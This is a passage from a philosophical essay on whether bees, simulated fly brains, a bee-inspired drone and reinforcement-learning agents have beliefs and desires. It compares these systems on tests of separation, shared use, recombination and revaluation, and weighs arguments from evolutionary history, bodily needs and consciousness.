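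With the 868-parameter network (3.4 kilobytes), the drone came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 m. For a large open field, the team added landmarks and used a network of 10,820 parameters (42.3 kilobytes). There the drone succeeded on 70 per cent of flights of 200 to 600 m. It did worse in strong wind, partly because it had to tilt, which distorted the pictures.

The drone's estimate of its position meets the tests fairly well. It can be wrong, and it is separate from the drone's current destination. The drone doesn't navigate by GPS, so it must use the same estimate to follow the outward route and to return. This counts as shared use only in a weak sense, because the engineers chose all the destinations.

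The learned views do worse because the drone can use them only to get home. If the network estimates that home is 4 m away, the drone turns in the estimated direction, moves 0.13 × 4 + 0.1 = 0.62 m, and takes another picture. The network's output both indicates where home is and sends the drone there, like the hen's food call in Millikan's example.

The drone's only goals are to reach the points on its preset route and return home. It turns back because it has finished the route, not because its battery is low. Nothing that happens to the drone can make home more or less valuable to it, so it can't pass the revaluation test.

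Ou and colleagues say that Bee-Nav doesn't yet involve a cognitive map. They suggest storing the positions of several places in one frame of reference centred on home, so that the drone could find shortcuts by subtracting vectors. This would be easy to add with ordinary programming, though harder with neural networks alone. Finding shortcuts this way evidently doesn't require much machinery, so a bee's brain is not too small for it, but that doesn't show that bees can do it.

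### A fly's wiring in a virtual body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had made a working copy of a fly's brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says the copy has "91% behavior accuracy". The figure seems to come from Shiu and colleagues' tests of their brain model, which Eon used, not from the behaviour of a whole fly.

In Eon Systems' video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and then eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few of the neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body set the fly's speed and direction and start its grooming. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, objects that the video really shows the body's software correcting the brain model's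 errors. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* accepts that the work is useful engineering but denies that it is an upload.

Realistic movement is weak evidence about the brain that produces it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers used deep learning to make a nematode worm's connectome control a virtual fly's body.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons and connected them to a virtual body by fixed rules rather than a trained controller of this kind. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas, but only 18 per cent after the researchers shuffled its connections. They concluded that navigation depends on the real wiring.

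In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the simulation and found that the wiring contributed much less than this suggests. A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its two sides. The network supplied only one number to this rule, the odour's "valence", which set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. Muñoz Arias then fixed the valence at +1, whatever the network did.

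| Odour sources reached, out of 32 | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Without the rule, the fly with real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that the rule computed the turn and that their tests concerned the valence. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations, the wiring alone produced some behaviour, such as extending the proboscis to sugar and resisting a push on a leg, but it did not produce coordinated walking.

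Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly could also learn. When they paired an odour with a punishment signal, the connections that favoured approach weakened, and all 20 trained flies then avoided the odour. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, because most of the Kenyon cells were active even without an odour. The pairing mattered only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent. Even then, the fly learned a value for the odour but kept no record of what the odour led to, and it had no hunger that could change how it used that value.

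### Whether a copied brain would have the same beliefs

These simulations leave out much of what a fly would need to have beliefs and desires, so they can't show whether a better copy would have them. Suppose we copied the wiring diagram of a bee that remembered clover 300 m east of its hive. In the circuit Le Moël and colleagues proposed, the strengths of sixteen synapses store a memory like this. A bee that had never left the hive would have the same connections with different strengths. Unless learning also changes the number of synapses, the wiring diagram would leave out the memory. It would also leave out the bee's continually updated home vector, which exists only as activity in a living brain.

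The copied wiring might still let the simulated bee form new beliefs if it could learn and had changing needs. Eon Systems says its simulated fly largely lacks learning, internal state and hormonal changes.

If a copy of a bee's brain also included the strengths of its synapses, its chemistry and its current activity, the copied bee might fly 300 m east in a virtual field and search for clover that had never been there. We would explain this search as we explain a displaced ant's, by an incorrect record of the animal's surroundings.

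Some philosophers would object that a state's content depends on its history, and the copy has only just come into existence. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts that a perfect replica of a person formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. Unlike that replica, the copied bee would have its synaptic strengths because of what the original bee learned. Its memory could therefore inherit the content of the original's memory, much as a photocopied map still shows the same town.

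### Two agents in three rooms

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to get more reward over time. Some of these programs store only the value of each action. Others learn a model of their world and search it for the best action.

Suppose a hall has a left door to a room with sugar and a right door to a room with water. The sugar gives a reward of 10 and the water a reward of 6. After exploring, the two kinds of agent would have stored the following:

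| Place and action | Value-only agent | Model-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, left door | Worth 10 | Leads to the sugar room |
| Hall, right door | Worth 6 | Leads to the water room |
| Sugar room, drink | Worth 10 | Gives a reward of 10 |
| Water room, drink | Worth 6 | Gives a reward of 6 |

Both agents go left. The experimenter then puts each agent directly into the sugar room, where the sugar has gone bad and gives no reward. Once the agents have learned this, the third row is 0 for both, and the experimenter returns them to the hall.

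The value-only agent goes left again, because its value for the left door is still 10. The model-using agent works out that the left door leads to a reward of 0 and the right door to 6, so it goes right on its first attempt.

The value-only agent has to make the trip to find out. It adjusts the door's value towards the immediate reward plus the best value available in the next room. With a learning rate of 0.5, and no discount for delayed rewards, the new value is

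10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 10) = 5.

This is less than 6, so the next time it goes right.

Both agents have four entries, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. Skill at a task doesn't explain it either. Butlin describes DQN, a value-only program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. If the reward changed, DQN would have to relearn the values of its actions, as the small value-only agent does.

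But a model isn't always enough to pass the test. In R-Max, the model-using method that Butlin describes, the agent stores an expected reward for each state, here each room. If the experimenter gave the agent bad sugar outside the three rooms, it would not connect this with the sugar room and would still turn left. To pass this version of the test, an agent must store what each room contains separately from how rewarding the contents are.

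A value-only agent could also appear to pass if it learned one set of values while hungry and another while thirsty. It could then switch between them without retraining, much as hunger switches a fly's sugar memories on and off. It would still fail if the sugar became harmful, which is another reason to test insects by making the food sickening as well as by feeding them until they are full.

(Researchers often treat value-only learning as a model of habit, as *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) does. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts link habit to repetition instead. Mizunami's crickets fit those accounts better, since they formed a habit only after long training, whereas a value-only agent ignores changes in an outcome's value from the start.)

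### Agents without beliefs

Butlin thinks both kinds of reinforcement learner are agents, because they learn to choose actions for their later effects. A program that learns only to label pictures isn't an agent, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Bee-Nav's network isn't an agent by this standard either, because it learned the right home vector for each picture, and its engineers wrote the program that turns vectors into flight.

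An agent in this sense need not have anything like a belief. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves "action for reasons" for agents that use a model to look ahead. Some newer work requires such a model for agency itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agents, natural or artificial, by their ability to model what would happen if they acted in various ways. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent to have a model of the world and to act on beliefs and desires.

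*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) attributes more to value-only agents, comparing them to people acting on fast, habitual thinking. But a person who walks to the bakery out of habit usually also believes that it sells bread and can use that belief if the habit fails, whereas a value-only agent has only its values to use.

The systems do as follows on the four tests:

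| System | Separation | Shared use | Recombination | Revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-Nav: position estimate | Yes | Yes, for destinations that engineers set | Any direction with any distance | No |
| Bee-Nav: learned views | No | No | Any direction with any distance, but only for home | No |
| Fly simulation with learning | No | No | Not tested | No |
| Value-only agent | No | No | No | No |
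| Model-using agent | Yes | Yes | Weak version | Yes, if it stores contents and worth separately |

The value-only agent fails on separation because the number 10 both records past reward and makes the agent go left. The model-using agent could use its record that the right door leads to water either to reach the water or to avoid it. It can also combine its records into routes it has never followed, though it can't form thoughts about anything outside its table.

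Agents based on large language models are harder to assess. An agent told that the sugar has gone bad will probably change its plan at once, and it can combine almost any two ideas in a sentence. But it learned from text in which people constantly describe what they believe and want, so it might produce the right behaviour by imitation. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) asks whether such networks build complex meanings out of parts or rely on useful but imperfect shortcuts. It presents evidence that training on text can teach a network to generalise to new combinations, which weakens the old argument that neural networks can't do this. The evidence doesn't show whether the network has separate states that work as beliefs and desires. Butlin denies that models trained only to predict the next word are agents, but that need not apply to models also trained by reinforcement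 learning on multi-step tasks.

### Reasons to treat insects and machines differently

An agent that uses a model with only a handful of entries can pass all four tests, at least if recombination means the weak version. Many people would rather reject the tests than accept that this agent has beliefs. Anyone who accepts the tests for bees but not for the agent has to explain the relevant difference between them.

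The three-room agent's programmer has divided its world into rooms, and the agent always receives its current location. A bee has to recognise places from changing views and learn which features of a landscape matter. This difference is a good reason to think that the bee's states represent far more than the agent's do. But it doesn't separate animals from machines in general, because Bee-Nav learns to find home from camera pictures. A robot could combine Bee-Nav's learned views with the three-room agent's search.

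Another proposed difference is that the bee's states got their functions from evolution, and theories like Millikan's hold that their content depends on those functions. Butlin, following Nicholas Shea, replies that learning from feedback can also create functions, because it keeps the features that have the right effects. Bee-Nav's network has its present parameters because they matched pictures to home vectors from the drone's own flight. There is therefore more reason to think that its states have content of their own than to think the same of a table of facts that a programmer typed in. A theory based on history would exclude some machines, but it gives no reason to exclude all of them.

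Bodily needs are a more serious difference between bees and the three-room agent. A bee that finds no food dies, while nothing bad happens to the agent if its reward is 0. If a desire is a state that represents how good an outcome is and combines with information to guide action, then the agent can want sugar even though a programmer chose the number 10. Bees didn't choose what to value either. The lack of needs matters more for whether the agent can be harmed than for whether it has desires. An agent could have goals in this sense without having any welfare, and we would then owe it nothing when its goals went unmet.

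The remaining question is whether such agents could have experiences. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that consciousness is inseparable from life. If Seth is right, no ordinary robot or simulated fly feels anything, however well it copies an insect. Andregg, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility that Eon's fly has experiences. Adamo objects that some robots would meet Klein and Barron's conditions for experience, which shows how hard it is to find a functional test that includes insects and excludes machines.

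Carruthers' conditions for belief and desire don't require experience. On his view, an unfeeling machine could have beliefs for the same reasons that an unfeeling bee could. Someone who thinks belief requires experience can exclude the machine, but would then have to show that bees feel something, not just that they navigate, before crediting them with beliefs.
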